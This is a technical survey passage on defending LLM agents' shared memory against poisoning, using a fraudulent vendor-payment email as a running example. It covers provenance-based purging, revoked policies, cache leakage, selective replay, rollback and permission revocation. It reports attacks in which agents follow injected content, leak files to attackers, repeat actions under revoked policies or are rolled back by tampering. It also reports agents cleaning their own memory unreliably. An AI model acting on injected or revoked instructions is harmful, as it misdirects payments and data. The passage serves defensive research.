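No attacks succeeded in the 1,320 episodes that APPA protected. Depending on the model and prompt, agents using APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of AgentThreatBench tasks and 87% to 91% of Bench-Corp tasks. Without enforcement, attacks succeeded in 40.0% to 69.2% of AgentThreatBench's chaos episodes, so APPA's result was not due to harmless attacks. But the 1,320 episodes repeated only 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 different attacks would be.

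Much of the completed work depended on the recovery steps. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88.0% of Bench-Corp episodes. The rate fell to 56.5% without child branches and to 35.0% when the agent could not use the monitor's suggested remedies. No attacks succeeded in either reduced version. The researchers had run the full version earlier, so the versions were not tested side by side.

APPA completed 146 of 300 memory tasks, compared with all 180 tasks about hijacked decisions. Roughly half of the failures came from three of the ten memory tasks, where scoring required an exact phrase that APPA's fixed-format answers often lacked. The protected agents wrote nothing to memory during the memory tasks, so these tasks did not test whether APPA can safely manage writes to a shared store.

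With the standard prompt, APPA completed 71 of 150 memory episodes, while one FIDES setup completed all 150. That setup did not check information passing from memory to the user, and 103 of 150 attacks succeeded against it under the chaos prompt.

The comparison with FIDES is also limited because APPA's designers chose the policies for the two FIDES setups. Attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of Bench-Corp episodes with these setups, but their policies lacked rules on exact recipients, the order of steps and outside approval, which Bench-Corp was built to test. The results compare particular configurations and do not show that FIDES is unable to enforce such rules.

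### Paying the vendor after M3

If the payments agent has already read M4 and wants to pay the account in M1, a ruling fits best. The approval request should show the payee and the amount, and state that the account number comes from the registry and that an email proposes a different account. The approval covers this payment only, and the agent remains untrusted.

If the vendor may really have changed banks, the user can call the vendor at a number the company already had on file. If the vendor confirms the change, the user endorses the new account number for that vendor, and the gate saves it as a separate trusted entry. M3 and M4 stay untrusted. Agents with clean contexts can then use the new entry without asking each time, but the agent that read M4 still needs a ruling. Two independent trusted sources could replace the call.

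A transformation could help with the email at step 195. Suppose the company wants to confirm a payment to the vendor without revealing its payment limit. A program could fill in a template with an invoice number and a date. It should take both from the company's trusted records, not from M5, because M3 might have led an agent to write the payment limit in M5's invoice number field, and copying that field would then reveal the limit.

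For future payments, the agent can read M1 and M2 and open a branch before it looks at M4. The branch answers yes or no to "Does the email propose a different account?" If the answer is yes, the agent asks the user; otherwise, it pays the account in M1. A false "yes" leads to an unnecessary phone call. A false "no" sends the money to the account in the registry, which may be out of date but which the email's sender did not choose. The company can therefore reasonably treat the answer as trusted. It could not safely trust an account number returned by the branch, because a fraudster could supply one in the correct format.

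## Finding and removing tainted or forbidden content

Suppose the user calls the vendor at step 200 and learns that it never changed banks, so M3 is fraudulent. The gate has kept M3 from causing a payment without approval, but M3 is still in the store, along with the two entries that agents based on it.

Untrusted content may stay under its low label, and the company may want to keep it. If a similar email arrives next month, an agent that can find M3 can tell the user somebody has tried this before. Forbidden content must be removed whatever its label. If an employee pastes a database password into a note, the note is trusted, but every agent that reads it may repeat the password in a summary or a log. The company can also declare M3 forbidden, because a low label does not stop an agent from quoting the false account number to a colleague who asks for it.

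Ordinary incident response does not remove tainted entries from the store. Singh and Singhal (2026) found that unauthorised behaviour continued after the standard steps of patching the vulnerable component, changing credentials and restarting the agent. It stopped only after they purged the memory, because a restarted agent can retrieve the same entries again.

Purging must also do more than hide content. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes forgetting, which makes a memory less likely to surface, from deletion, which changes what remains stored or active. If a search only ranks a password lower, a later query that matches it closely can still retrieve it.

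### Tracing what came from the bad entry

The provenance record forms a graph, with an arrow from each entry to every entry that an agent wrote after reading it. The payments store has four arrows:

M1 → M4, M3 → M4, M2 → M5, M4 → M5.

For a set F of bad entries, the derivation closure C(F) contains F and every entry reachable from F by following arrows. Here C({M3}) = {M3, M4, M5}. M6 has no arrows, so it is not in the closure.

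| Method | Entries removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete M3 alone | M3 | M4 and M5 still carry the email's influence |
| Delete the closure | M3, M4, M5 | M1, M2 and M6 survive |
| Roll back to step 179 | M3, M4, M5, M6 | The company loses a good office address |
| Delete the closure when M3 → M4 is missing | M3 | M4 and M5 stay in use |
| Delete the closure when M4 → M5 is missing | M3, M4 | The payment plan stays in use |

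No method recalls the email that went out at step 195, so somebody has to check what it told the vendor.

Ding and colleagues point out that a fact deleted from one place may survive in raw logs, summaries, search indexes, cached prompts, shared memories and stored procedures. If a system writes summaries without recording their inputs, it has no record of which summaries to check when a source is deleted.

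In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that six existing memory systems kept 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected entries in service after a source was gone or out of date. The researchers' own system kept none, which follows from its design as long as the provenance record is complete. Removing 1% of the links in that record left 17.7% of the affected entries in service, and removing 5% left 61.8%.

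Small gaps matter this much because one missing link can hide everything beyond it. In a chain of 19 links that each have a 1% chance of being missing, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99¹⁹, or about 17%.

### Keeping a lineage record

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a record built for this kind of tracing. Every entry carries its writer's digital signature and a list of parent entries, each weighted from 0 to 1 by how strongly it influenced the new entry. A separate log, which programs can only add to, holds a hash of each entry's identifier and signature. Deleting an entry adds a "tombstone" to the log that names the entry and gives the reason, so nobody can erase an entry without leaving a trace. Since the log does not contain the entry's text, a company could destroy a leaked password and still prove when it did so.

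An untrusted label passes along a link only if the link's weight exceeds a threshold τ. If every link on a path from an untrusted entry is above τ, the entry at the end is untrusted too. Louck's objection concerned the language model that may set these weights, and long chains make the problem worse. In one test, Ouyang and Hou used scripted weights that began at 0.9 and fell by 30% at each step:

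wₖ = 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹.

With a threshold of τ = 0.3, the first four links count, but the fifth does not because its weight is about 0.22. The fifth summary of a fraudulent email would appear untainted unless operators distrust entries with no strong parent, which would cause more false alarms.

MemLineage also offers a simpler rule that gives full weight to everything the agent had retrieved. This rule misses none of the retrieved parents but also includes entries that the bad one never influenced. It is safer for removal, because a closure that is too wide causes some rework, while one that is too narrow leaves the fraud in place.

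### The removal procedure

The company can remove M3 and its effects in six steps.

1. Stop further reads and writes. Nobody yet knows how far the content has spread, so the gate freezes everything written since the email arrived and holds outgoing actions.
2. Preserve the evidence. The operator copies the affected entries, their labels and the log to storage that no agent can read. If the content is a password, the copy is itself a risk, so the operator should keep the text only if investigators need it. The company also has to change the password, since deletion does not undo a leak.
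3. Locate the source by following the arrows backwards from the symptom. A wrong account number in M5 leads to M2 and M4, and from M4 to M1 and M3. Of the original sources, only M3 contains the number.
4. Compute the closure forwards from the source and quarantine it, which means keeping the entries but barring them from searches and prompts. The gate can now release everything else, including M6.
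5. Delete, correct or regenerate each quarantined entry, dealing with parents before the entries that depend on them.
6. Check that nothing returns.

Zhao and colleagues also withdraw the whole closure before repairing any of it. Without this step, a repair took about half as long, but every affected entry remained available during the repair. A payments agent could have read M5 while another agent was still rewriting M4.

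In *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026), a common format for memory operations, the recovery tool can list every planned action before taking any, and operators can restore what it deletes. Restorable deletion suits M3, but a password needs to be deleted permanently.

### Choosing between deletion and repair

Deletion is right for an entry that has no legitimate basis without the bad source, such as M3. Correction works when a replacement is available, as when the registry itself publishes a new number for M1. If a fixed program produced an entry, the system can rerun the program on the remaining inputs. If a model wrote the entry, a model can regenerate it, provided enough good material is left.

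M4 and M5 fall into this last group. An agent with a clean context writes a new M4 from M1 alone, then a new M5 from M2 and the new M4. Deleting the email's account number from the old M4 would be quicker, but the email may also have affected what the analyst left out. The agents that read M3 still have it in their contexts, so those contexts need to be cleaned separately.

When a closure contains hundreds of entries, regenerating all of them may cost too much. Zhao and colleagues treat the choice as an optimisation problem. For entry i, let xᵢ be 1 if the system repairs it and 0 if not, let wᵢ be its value and cᵢ the cost of the repair, and let λ set the price of work. The system maximises

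Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ)xᵢ, subject to xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever i needs the repaired version of j.

The constraint prevents a new M5 from going into service without a new M4. Minimum cut, a standard graph algorithm, solves the problem exactly. In tests on records of agents using tools and long-term memory, it recovered at least 91% as much as attempting every repair did, at 57% to 76% of the cost.

Attempting every repair restored only 5.5% to 48.8% of the repairable entries, depending on the data and the kind of change. Deletions were the hardest to repair, because many derived entries could not be rebuilt without the deleted source. A company should expect to lose useful memory in a thorough removal.

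Replacements need checking too. Checking only the format let through 88.6% of bad replacements, and testing only on tasks let through 29.8%. The full set of checks let none through in these experiments, but passing them does not guarantee that a replacement is right in every future context.

Cleaning the store also doesn't change a model already trained on its contents. Repairing only the store left one such model with a score of 12.5% on a measure of how well it suppressed the deleted material. Adjusting the model as well raised the score to 86.4%.

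### Whether every derived entry needs repair

A conclusion can still be right when one of its sources is wrong. Suppose a rule requires payment when either the registry or the bank confirms an account. If both have confirmed it, the rule still requires payment after one confirmation is lost.

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran 50 simulated histories. In each, an assistant received 24 true-or-false facts about suppliers, six of them wrong at first, and stored conclusions drawn from them by fixed rules. When the researchers corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, later answers were right 90.7% of the time. Removing the conclusion raised accuracy to 99.6%. But only about a quarter of the entries derived from a corrected fact needed repair.

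They then asked a language model to record only the inputs that materially supported each conclusion. With five levels of reasoning, these links covered about half of the derived entries but still reached 95% to 100% of the wrong ones. The same number of random links reached about two-thirds.

The model's links worked because they nearly always included a certificate, a set of inputs that guarantees the conclusion as long as none of them changes, even if other inputs do. Chae and colleagues prove that repairs along such links keep the store consistent, provided each conclusion followed correctly from its inputs and every repair rereads all the inputs, including those without a recorded link.

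The shortcut of recording an input only if changing it alone would change the conclusion missed about 15% to 17% of the wrong entries in the experiments. For example, suppose a rule needs two confirmations out of four and three are positive. Changing any one input would not change the conclusion, so the shortcut records no links. If two of the three positives were later corrected, the conclusion would be wrong, but the missing links would leave it undetected.

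These savings apply to honest mistakes, because in the simulations a fact could affect a conclusion only by being true or false. An email can influence M4 in other ways, so after an attack the company should treat the whole closure as suspect. The savings also shrink when each step depends entirely on the one before. On a public set of questions with that structure, 94% to 100% of the derived entries changed when their source did.

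### Revoked instructions

Origin labels cannot identify a revoked instruction, because it came from the right person through the right channel. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) examined whether five memory systems keep agents from acting on a policy an organisation has withdrawn. Most of their nine scenarios paired an old policy that allowed something harmful, such as sending personal data to outside vendors, with a new policy that forbade it.

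Two of the systems, Graphiti by default and mem0 with one setting changed, returned the old policy in every scenario and ranked it above the new one. Across nine models, agents then took the harmful action in 699 of 1,620 trials. A filter that withheld records marked as revoked reduced this to zero. But the filter works only if the old policy has been marked. When the researchers supplied the policy change as ordinary text, Graphiti marked the old version in four of the nine scenarios, Zep in six, and the other three systems in none.

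The filter was also much less effective once an agent had recorded its own decision. In a further experiment on Graphiti, agents had imitation tools that only logged each attempt. The first agent used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs and wrote down its decision. A second agent, asked an ordinary question about operations, repeated the unsafe action in 42 of those 62 runs. When the filter was applied to the second agent's search, the agent still repeated the action in 13. The filter removed the revoked policy but not the decision derived from it, much as deleting M3 leaves M4 in place.

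The way a harmful decision enters the store strongly affects whether later agents repeat it. When the researchers saved harmful decisions as explicit records, the next agent chose the harmful action in 71.6% of runs despite the filter, and the third agent after the original did so in 83.1%. When the decisions went through Graphiti's normal process for extracting facts, which discarded most of them, the rates were 7.5% and 12.8%. An application that keeps a journal of its agents' decisions is closer to the first case.

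Having a second agent review a decision offers little protection if it reads from the same store. When one agent had acted on the revoked policy, a reviewing agent with a separately worded question chose the same action in 341 of 354 runs. When the filter applied to every agent's search from the start, none of them chose that action. A revocation should therefore take effect immediately at every read, and the gate should identify everything agents wrote while relying on the old rule, along with everything derived from it.

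### Containing agents that are still running

Quarantining entries does not stop an agent that has already read them. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that follows bad data through running agents and blocks the actions it could reach. A monitor on each machine logs what every agent reads, writes and does, and a central controller joins these logs into one graph. After an alert, the controller can trace backwards to a likely cause and forwards to everything affected.

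The forward trace takes account of time. If X₀ is the set of original faults, then

v is tainted if v ∈ X₀, or if v used some tainted u at or after the moment u became tainted.

An agent that read a file on Monday is not affected by what an attacker put in it on Tuesday.

Airlock can respond in two ways. Full quarantine pauses every tainted agent and blocks its output. With the optimised cut, Airlock searches for the least disruptive set of restrictions that separates the bad data from every protected action, such as a device command, and considers only restrictions that can take effect in time. Because agents keep working during the calculation, the controller first applies a broad hold, waits until every machine confirms it and the logs agree, and then lifts the holds it does not need.

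In one test, a corrupted schedule entered a smart-home service. When a late alert came, 15 of 81 tasks were tainted and 13 harmful lamp commands were still to come. Blocking the faulty schedule at its source stopped none of the 13, because the assistant had already read it. Both of Airlock's responses stopped all 13 and left an unrelated automation agent running. The optimised cut also let the assistant keep answering users, but many of those answers relied on the corrupted schedule. Similarly, at the payments company, a cut that blocked only transfers would let the analyst keep telling staff about the fraudulent account.

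The researchers also compared Airlock with the controls in two widely used agent frameworks. In A2A, cancelling the faulty agent prevented further harm in 12 of 42 runs, while cancelling everything prevented it every time but kept none of the work at risk. Rolling back to a checkpoint in LangGraph prevented further harm in all 18 runs, but it kept only 16% of the work and repeated 25 external actions. Similarly, after a rollback to step 179, agents that redo the later steps may send the vendor a second email or payment. Airlock prevented further harm in all 42 runs. Its full quarantine kept a median of 83% of the work, and its optimised cut kept all of it.

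These results assume that every action passes through the monitors and that the alert names the right source. The central log also has to keep up with the agents. When the researchers spread 63 agents over 63 simulated sites, the log fell up to 91 seconds behind, and only one of 22 runs avoided further harm. Airlock also leaves memory unchanged. When the alert came late, the home assistant gave no correct answers under any strategy, because the corrupted schedule was already in its shared memory.

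### How well cleaning works

Munirathinam tested seven ways to clean a store containing 30 planted entries. The entries were of five types: direct falsehoods, laundered ones, dormant ones that wait for a trigger, harmful procedures, and instructions embedded in otherwise good entries. If E is the share of planted entries removed, U the share of useful memory kept and R the resistance to the bad content coming back, the score is

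[2EU / (E + U)] × R.

Doing nothing makes E zero and wiping the store makes U zero, so both score zero.

Purging everything from untrusted sources did best, scoring 0.64 and removing the first four types. A set of content detectors scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing. Those detectors look for typical attack phrases and leaked secrets, but the planted entries were plausible statements, so the test does not rule out better detectors. Searching by content still makes sense for a leaked password, because the company knows exactly what text to look for.

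The embedded instructions sat inside legitimate entries from trusted sources, so purging by source missed them, and no automatic method removed them without also destroying good data. Munirathinam's tool quarantines such entries for a person to review. He built both the tool and the benchmark, and the test used a single small store, so the ranking of methods is more informative than the exact scores.

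Agents are unreliable at cleaning up their own memory. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted harmful content in 310 tasks and ran them on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. Where the content took hold, they asked the agent to repair its memory without saying which entry was bad. On average, agents removed or neutralised the harmful content in 86.3% of these cases but kept all the memories they were supposed to keep in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%.

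The rate of complete repair ranged from 21.2% to 93.3%, with both extremes coming from the same memory system, A-MEM, paired with different agent software and models. Each combination ran each task only once, and another model judged most of the results, matching human reviewers' judgments about 91% of the time. The main lesson for the payments company is to measure how many good memories are lost as well as how many bad ones are removed. It should also have the gate use the provenance record to select which entries to delete, since an agent asked to tidy the store might delete M6 along with M3.

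Deletion usually works when the operator knows what to delete. In *MemPoison* (2026), deleting a known planted entry from the store and repeating the search restored normal behaviour in over 90% of the cases that had gone wrong. Showing that nothing derived from the entry remains is harder. Chen, Feng and colleagues point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) that one successful path is enough to demonstrate an attack, but a recovery has to cover every place where the content could become active again. Their survey of the field found little evidence on repairing derived entries or on what happens once agents resume learning.

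For M3, the final check should cover entries, indexes, caches and backups, and include a test in which a clean agent looks up the vendor's account. The company should repeat the check after the next mailbox import because the fraudulent email is still in the inbox. Unless the gate keeps a record of the messages it has purged, the researcher will read the email again and write M3 back into the store.

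## Restoring the authority an agent had before

Suppose the gate has removed M3, and clean agents have written new versions of M4 and M5. The payments agent that read the old M4 still needs approval for every payment. Biba's remedy was to restart the program, but restarting an agent in the middle of a long task can discard a lot of good work.

### The condition for restoration

The agent can regain its authority once its state matches what would exist if no agent had ever read the email, which is the deletion form of noninterference used as a target for repair. The monitor then recomputes the agent's label by combining the labels of everything left in its context. If the payments agent's new context holds only M1 and M2, it becomes trusted again and can pay the vendor, but its reader set stays at staff because of M2. If it had also read an unrelated web page at step 150, it would stay untrusted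 after the email was removed. An operator who just reset the label to "trusted" would miss the web page and in effect endorse everything in the context, including text nobody had checked.

The agent cannot make this decision, since a model misled by the email could also be misled into declaring itself clean. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) describes a defence that returns high-risk capabilities only after a context reset or after a mechanism outside the model has cleared the content. That mechanism could be a fixed validation rule, a signature check or a person's explicit approval. Many agents load memory files automatically when they start, so a reset alone may bring the bad text back. The defence therefore blocks tainted files from loading into any context that still has high-risk capabilities.

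### Where the email survives after deletion

Deleting M3 from the store leaves its text in the conversations, summaries and unfinished plans of agents that have read it. Resetting an agent's message history also does not undo what the agent has already written elsewhere, as *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) notes.

The model's cached computations can also preserve information from the email. As a model reads, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token (a word or part of a word) and uses them to produce later tokens. Serving software often keeps these numbers in a key-value cache to save time. If a program deletes a message from the conversation but keeps the session's cache, the model's next output can still depend on that message.

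In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this with seven open-weight models. An agent read text that named an attacker's address as the recipient of a sensitive file. The application rejected that line of work and removed it from the conversation, then asked the agent to deliver the file. In 25 of 63 cases the agent sent it to the attacker, although the request did not contain the attacker's address. Rebuilding the cache from the cleaned conversation reduced this to zero, as did cutting the cache back to the point before the rejected text or restoring an earlier copy of the cache.

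Two models failed in all nine of their cases, and three failed in none. But a model that ignores the deleted text today still has it in its working state. Even text that stated a recipient without giving any command caused 7 of the 25 failures. Every failure disappeared when the researchers replaced the attacker's tokens in the cache with the same number of neutral ones, so the longer cache did not cause the failures.

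The problem arises only when a program keeps a session's cache across the deletion. Caches that match stored computations against the exact text of each new request are safe, because they never reuse computations for text the request lacks. Zhang and Yang could not tell which kind commercial providers use internally, but a company that runs its own models can check. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, includes the cache in a complete rollback, along with session history and uncommitted memory writes.

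### Replaying only the later steps

Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, work out how much of a session a system has to repeat. Let Rₖ be the working state after step k, which covers the cache, working memory and pending plans. Let oₖ be the outside input at that step, such as a user's message or a tool's reply. The model and the program around it together act as a function F:

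Rₖ = F(Rₖ₋₁, oₖ).

The unwanted content enters the session at step t, and the session is now at step T. R′ₖ is the state at step k of an imaginary session with the same inputs except that content. The aim is to reach R′_T.

The two sessions start from the same state and receive the same inputs before step t, so Rₖ = R′ₖ for every k < t. The real session has already computed this shared prefix, so it does not need to be computed again.

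From step t onwards, each new state depends on the whole of the previous state, so nobody can certify anything the model wrote in that period as clean without proof of which parts of its context it used. The boundary is therefore a point in time, which makes it cruder than the derivation closure, which follows links between stored entries. But it applies only to the model's output. The system can still use recorded outside inputs, so it can feed in M6 again exactly as the user typed it.

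The splicing theorem joins the two parts. Restore Rₜ₋₁, then run F on the remaining inputs with the content removed. The result is exactly R′_T under three assumptions:

1. The model's output is deterministic, or the replay uses the same random draws.
2. The cleaned inputs are the ones the agent would have received if the content had never arrived.
3. No outside effect since step t is permanent, so the system can return the environment to a snapshot and the tools will give the right replies.

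The proof is by induction. The two sessions agree at step t − 1, and if they agree at one step, they agree at the next because both use the same function and receive the same input.

The replay takes T − t + 1 steps. No exact method can guarantee fewer if it can only copy stored states or run F to advance a state by one step. In the worst case, the content changed every state from step t onwards, so the latest usable state is Rₜ₋₁, and reaching step T from there takes T − t + 1 runs of F.

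The three agents and the payments store count as one system here. The email arrived at step 180 and the log has reached step 200, so replay takes 200 − 180 + 1 = 21 steps, compared with 200 for a full restart. This bound is in steps rather than time. Some of the 21 steps take little time, because feeding recorded text back to a model is much faster than having it write new text.

This example breaks the second and third assumptions. The user phoned the vendor at step 200 only because of the email, so that call would not have happened in the imaginary session. The email at step 195 has left the company and cannot be recalled. The first assumption often fails too, because a company using a hosted model may have no control over the model's random draws. Replay can then at best offer the same range of likely behaviour as a clean session. That is still the right target, but somebody has to handle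 the phone call and the sent email separately.

### Testing whether agents have forgotten

Yao and colleagues built 280 test sessions from three benchmarks and ran most of their tests on Llama-3.1-8B. In each session, the agent read a target fact, used it in further work, and then received a request to forget it. The researchers then asked for something the fact would help with. In a smaller test, they also asked the agent six kinds of question, including "what were you told to forget?" The ranges below cover the three benchmarks.

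| Method | Target leaked in a later task | Target leaked under at least one of six questions |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86–100% | 100% |
| Delete the memory record | 86–100% | Not reported |
| Tell the agent to forget | 0–72% | 100% |
| Remove the source but keep what the agent derived from it | 39–94% | 73–97% |
| Selective replay | 0% | 0% |

Telling the agent to forget a fact leaves the fact in its context and adds an instruction not to mention it. The 0% in that row comes from a benchmark whose task never required the fact.

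Another experiment tested agents' actions rather than their text. An agent had to choose between two nearly equivalent providers after the user had revoked a preference against one of them. When the researchers removed the source but kept the agent's own notes, the agent still avoided that provider in 80% of episodes. It never mentioned the revoked preference, so a search for forbidden words would have found nothing. Agents that had never seen the preference avoided the provider in 32% of episodes, so the leftover influence was 48 percentage points. After selective replay, the rate was also 32%.

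Redacting the transcript, including the agent's summary, did no better at first, because the agent had paraphrased the preference. The effect largely disappeared once the researchers added the provider's exact name to the list of words to remove. Removing listed words helps with a known account number, but not with a vague suspicion about a vendor that the email may have left in an agent's notes.

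Partial repairs of the cache also failed. Cutting out only the target's own tokens left the fact leaking in up to 93% of sessions, because the model had computed the surrounding values while reading the target. It also made the agent's actions differ more from a clean agent's than leaving the cache alone did. Removing the target and everything derived from it stopped the leaks but left the agent without summaries and plans that a clean agent would have had.

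Labels limit what a contaminated agent can do, but they don't remove the contamination. A simplified version of FIDES that checked only identifiers in tool calls leaked at about the same rate as no defence, because the target also appeared in free text. With replay added, nothing leaked.

Replay processed an average of 133 tokens, compared with 1,235 for a full restart. Much of that saving came from reusing the shared prefix, since a restart with an ordinary prefix cache needed only 202. The remaining difference depended on information about which later turns were independent of the target, which a real monitor would rarely have. The models were also small, and the test system always had a record of where the target had entered. The evidence that deletion fails is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact savings.

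### Choosing how to rebuild the context

A company that cannot meet the conditions for exact replay has other options.

| Method | What happens in the payments example | Old steps repeated | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean restart | All the work runs again from step 1 without the email | 200 | Slow, and may repeat outside actions |
| Checkpoint restore | Everything returns to step 179 | 0 | Loses M6 and may revive old permissions |
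| Selective replay | Everything returns to step 179, then the later steps run without the email | 21 | Needs a complete record of inputs and a way to handle outside effects |
| Rebuilding from approved items | A new context receives the task, M1, M2 and M6 | 0 | Loses anything that nobody has approved |

The state at step 179 is clean but out of date. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores an agent's context and environment together, then gives the agent information from its earlier attempts. This information can help the agent avoid repeating an honest mistake. After an attack, however, it could carry the email's influence into the restored session, so the monitor would have to give it the same label as the context it came from.

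In *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the last option, which they call clean-room recovery. A planning agent sent a coding agent a message containing an unauthorised instruction. A checker outside the models rejected programs that broke the policy. The system then built a new context from the user's task, the policy and any claims in the message that matched trusted records. It left out the message's wording and the rejected program.

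When the system instead retried with the message and the rejected program still in the context, it produced a correct and safe program in at most 8.5% of trials. For tasks that didn't need the message, starting again with only the task worked slightly better than clean-room recovery for two of the three models. With Qwen3.5-9B on one benchmark, for example, starting again had a success rate of 85.4%, compared with 82.9% for clean-room recovery.

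Clean-room recovery had a clearer advantage when the message contained something the coder needed. In the best case, it succeeded in 63.0% of trials, compared with 18.5% when the system discarded the whole message. In the worst case, its success rate was only two percentage points higher. In these trials, a trusted record always contained the needed fact, which won't be true of every useful message. An attacker may also influence which confirmed facts reach the new context, because the system finds them by reading the attacker's message.

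For the payments agent, rebuilding from approved items is probably the most practical choice. The agent needs only a few facts, and the gate can select them without reading M4, using a fixed list for this kind of task. Replay makes more sense for an agent that has done hours of work that nobody can reduce to a few approved entries.

### Old checkpoints and revoked permissions

A checkpoint contains old permissions as well as old data. If the user withdrew an agent's permission to edit vendor records at step 185, restoring the state from step 179 would bring the permission back unless the system kept a record of the withdrawal outside the checkpointed state.

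*ClawMMU*, the agent memory manager, has a design for this. Each source has a revocation counter, and each derived entry records the counters of all its direct and indirect sources. An entry's stored label remains valid only if

recorded(s) = current(s) for every source s.

Suppose every counter starts at 0. The old M4 recorded 0 for both M1 and M3. When the user revokes M3, its counter rises to 1, and both M4 and M5 fail the check. M6 stays valid because it has no link to M3. The current counters are stored outside the checkpoints, so restoring a copy of M4 from last week cannot make it valid again. The check runs when an agent loads or uses an entry, so it also catches undiscovered copies in caches and search indexes.

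ClawMMU is stricter than the other systems about anything a model writes. It treats the model as an untrusted source, so even a clean agent's new M4 can't supply a payment's account number without the owner's approval. The payments agent should take the number from M1 instead. An earlier approval for regular payments also stops applying if untrusted content has entered the context. Nobody has built ClawMMU yet, so its overhead and the number of approvals it would need are unknown.

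An attacker with access to the storage can also restore old state on purpose. *ELEPHANTAGENT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an agent whose memory file first recorded the approval of an outside code reviewer and later recorded its withdrawal. After the researchers restored the first version, the unprotected agent sent confidential code to the outside reviewer in all 10 trials. Each of the five other defences they tested failed in at least seven trials. A version of MemLineage failed in all 10 because the old entries still had valid signatures.

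ElephantAgent instead keeps a hash of the latest approved state in a separate ledger, which runs on several machines with protected hardware. Before the agent handles each request, a checker recomputes the hash of the agent's tools, instructions, conversation and notes. If it differs from the latest hash in the ledger, the agent doesn't run. This stopped the attack in all 10 trials.

The same ledger supports recovery when harmful text has arrived by a permitted route, as M3 did. The procedure has four steps:

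1. An auditor reads the verified history and finds the first step at which the unwanted content entered.
2. The system selects the latest saved state before that step and checks it against its original record in the ledger.
3. The system adds a final entry to the old ledger that no possible state can match, so the agent can never resume from the polluted history.
4. The system starts a new ledger with the restored state as its first entry.

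Without the third step, somebody could restore the polluted state later, and the old ledger would still accept it as the latest version.

In 10 trials with an injected notice, the auditor (GPT-6 Astra) correctly named the step where the notice entered each time, and every recovery succeeded in about two seconds. The auditor flagged none of 10 clean sessions. The sessions were only five steps long, so finding the entry point in months of history could be much harder. If the auditor picks a step that is too late, the restored state will be authentic but still contain the bad text.

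As with any rollback, the user has to redo legitimate changes made after the chosen point. The hash covers only part of the agent's state, so an operator must separately handle the rest, including cached computations.

### Keeping backups out of reach

None of these methods works if the agent can change or delete the backup. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) compares backups stored under the agent's account with backups stored under a separate, protected account. The agents studied run on a user's computer and keep their memory, instructions and settings in files. Both kinds of backup could repair ordinary damage, but only the protected backup survived when the attack also destroyed any backups it could reach. In all eight further attacks, protected backups restored the exact files.

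Marking a file as read-only gives much less protection than using a separate account. In tests, it stopped direct edits, but an agent that controlled the folder could still delete the file or replace it. Stronger operating system controls blocked all six kinds of change tested, but they also blocked updates that the user had approved. A backup rarely needs updates from the agent, so it can have the stronger protection with little inconvenience. The provenance record, revocation counters and log of outside actions need the same protection.

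Chen and colleagues left open how to choose a safe point to restore. A recent backup may contain the attack, and restoring an older one loses more work. Across four kinds of work, the average number of memory, instruction and settings files changed per session ranged from 0.15 to 2.09. These figures cover single sessions, so they are little help in estimating how much would be lost by restoring a month-old backup. In the payments example, the company could use the provenance record to identify step 180 and, if it made frequent backups, restore the state from just before that step.

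### Permissions granted while tainted

An agent may have passed permissions to others before anyone found the problem. A grant is a kind of write, so the gate should have held any grant that a tainted agent proposed. But a user may still have approved some grants because of the email.

Database designers faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, defined revoking a grant to mean that the permissions end up as if the grant had never occurred. If the recipient has passed the permission to others, the system may have to revoke those grants too, and any that follow from them, a process called recursive revocation.

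X may also hold the permission from somebody else, and that can support some of the grants X made. Let g be the time at which X passed the permission on. Among the grants to X that still stand and allow X to pass it on, let m be the time of the earliest. X's grant survives only if

m < g.

Suppose email M4 leads the user, at step 186, to let the analyst edit vendor records and share that permission. The analyst shares it with the researcher at step 188. At step 191, the operator gives the analyst the same permission for an unrelated reason. The company then revokes the grant from step 186. The analyst keeps the permission because of the operator's grant. The researcher loses it because that grant came after step 188, and without M4 the analyst would have had nothing to share at that step.

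A monitor that checked only whether the analyst still had the permission would leave the researcher's in place. A simple check can also fail when two agents have granted the same permission to each other, because each agent's grant still seems to support the other's after the original grant is gone. Comparing times avoids both mistakes.

*An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) proposed a way to revoke a user's permission without revoking the permissions that user had granted to others. This works when an employee changes jobs after granting permissions for good reasons. It would be wrong here, because the reason for the first grant was false.

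Revoking a permission may not stop work that is already under way. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a queue that accepts a job before the controller cancels the task, revokes the credential and detects that the process has exited. The queue can still run the job. If the payments agent had scheduled a transfer for midnight, stopping the agent at noon might not prevent the transfer.

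The method first blocks new work under the old permission. Each outside service then installs its own barrier and accounts for the jobs it has already accepted, including messages travelling between services. If any service gives no clear answer, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success. Work that also has valid support from another source may continue only after the system explicitly moves it to that source.

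In a small software test, a scheduled action went through in two runs that used only cancellation and in one that withdrew the permission without adding barriers. The action failed in two runs that withdrew the permission and added barriers. The method can't return a positive result for a bank or other service that offers no way to query or block its pending jobs.

### Effects that cannot be undone

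Agents restored to step 179 would not know that they had sent the email at step 195, and might send it again. The restored state should therefore match the imaginary clean session, except that it also keeps a trusted record of every permanent outside action.

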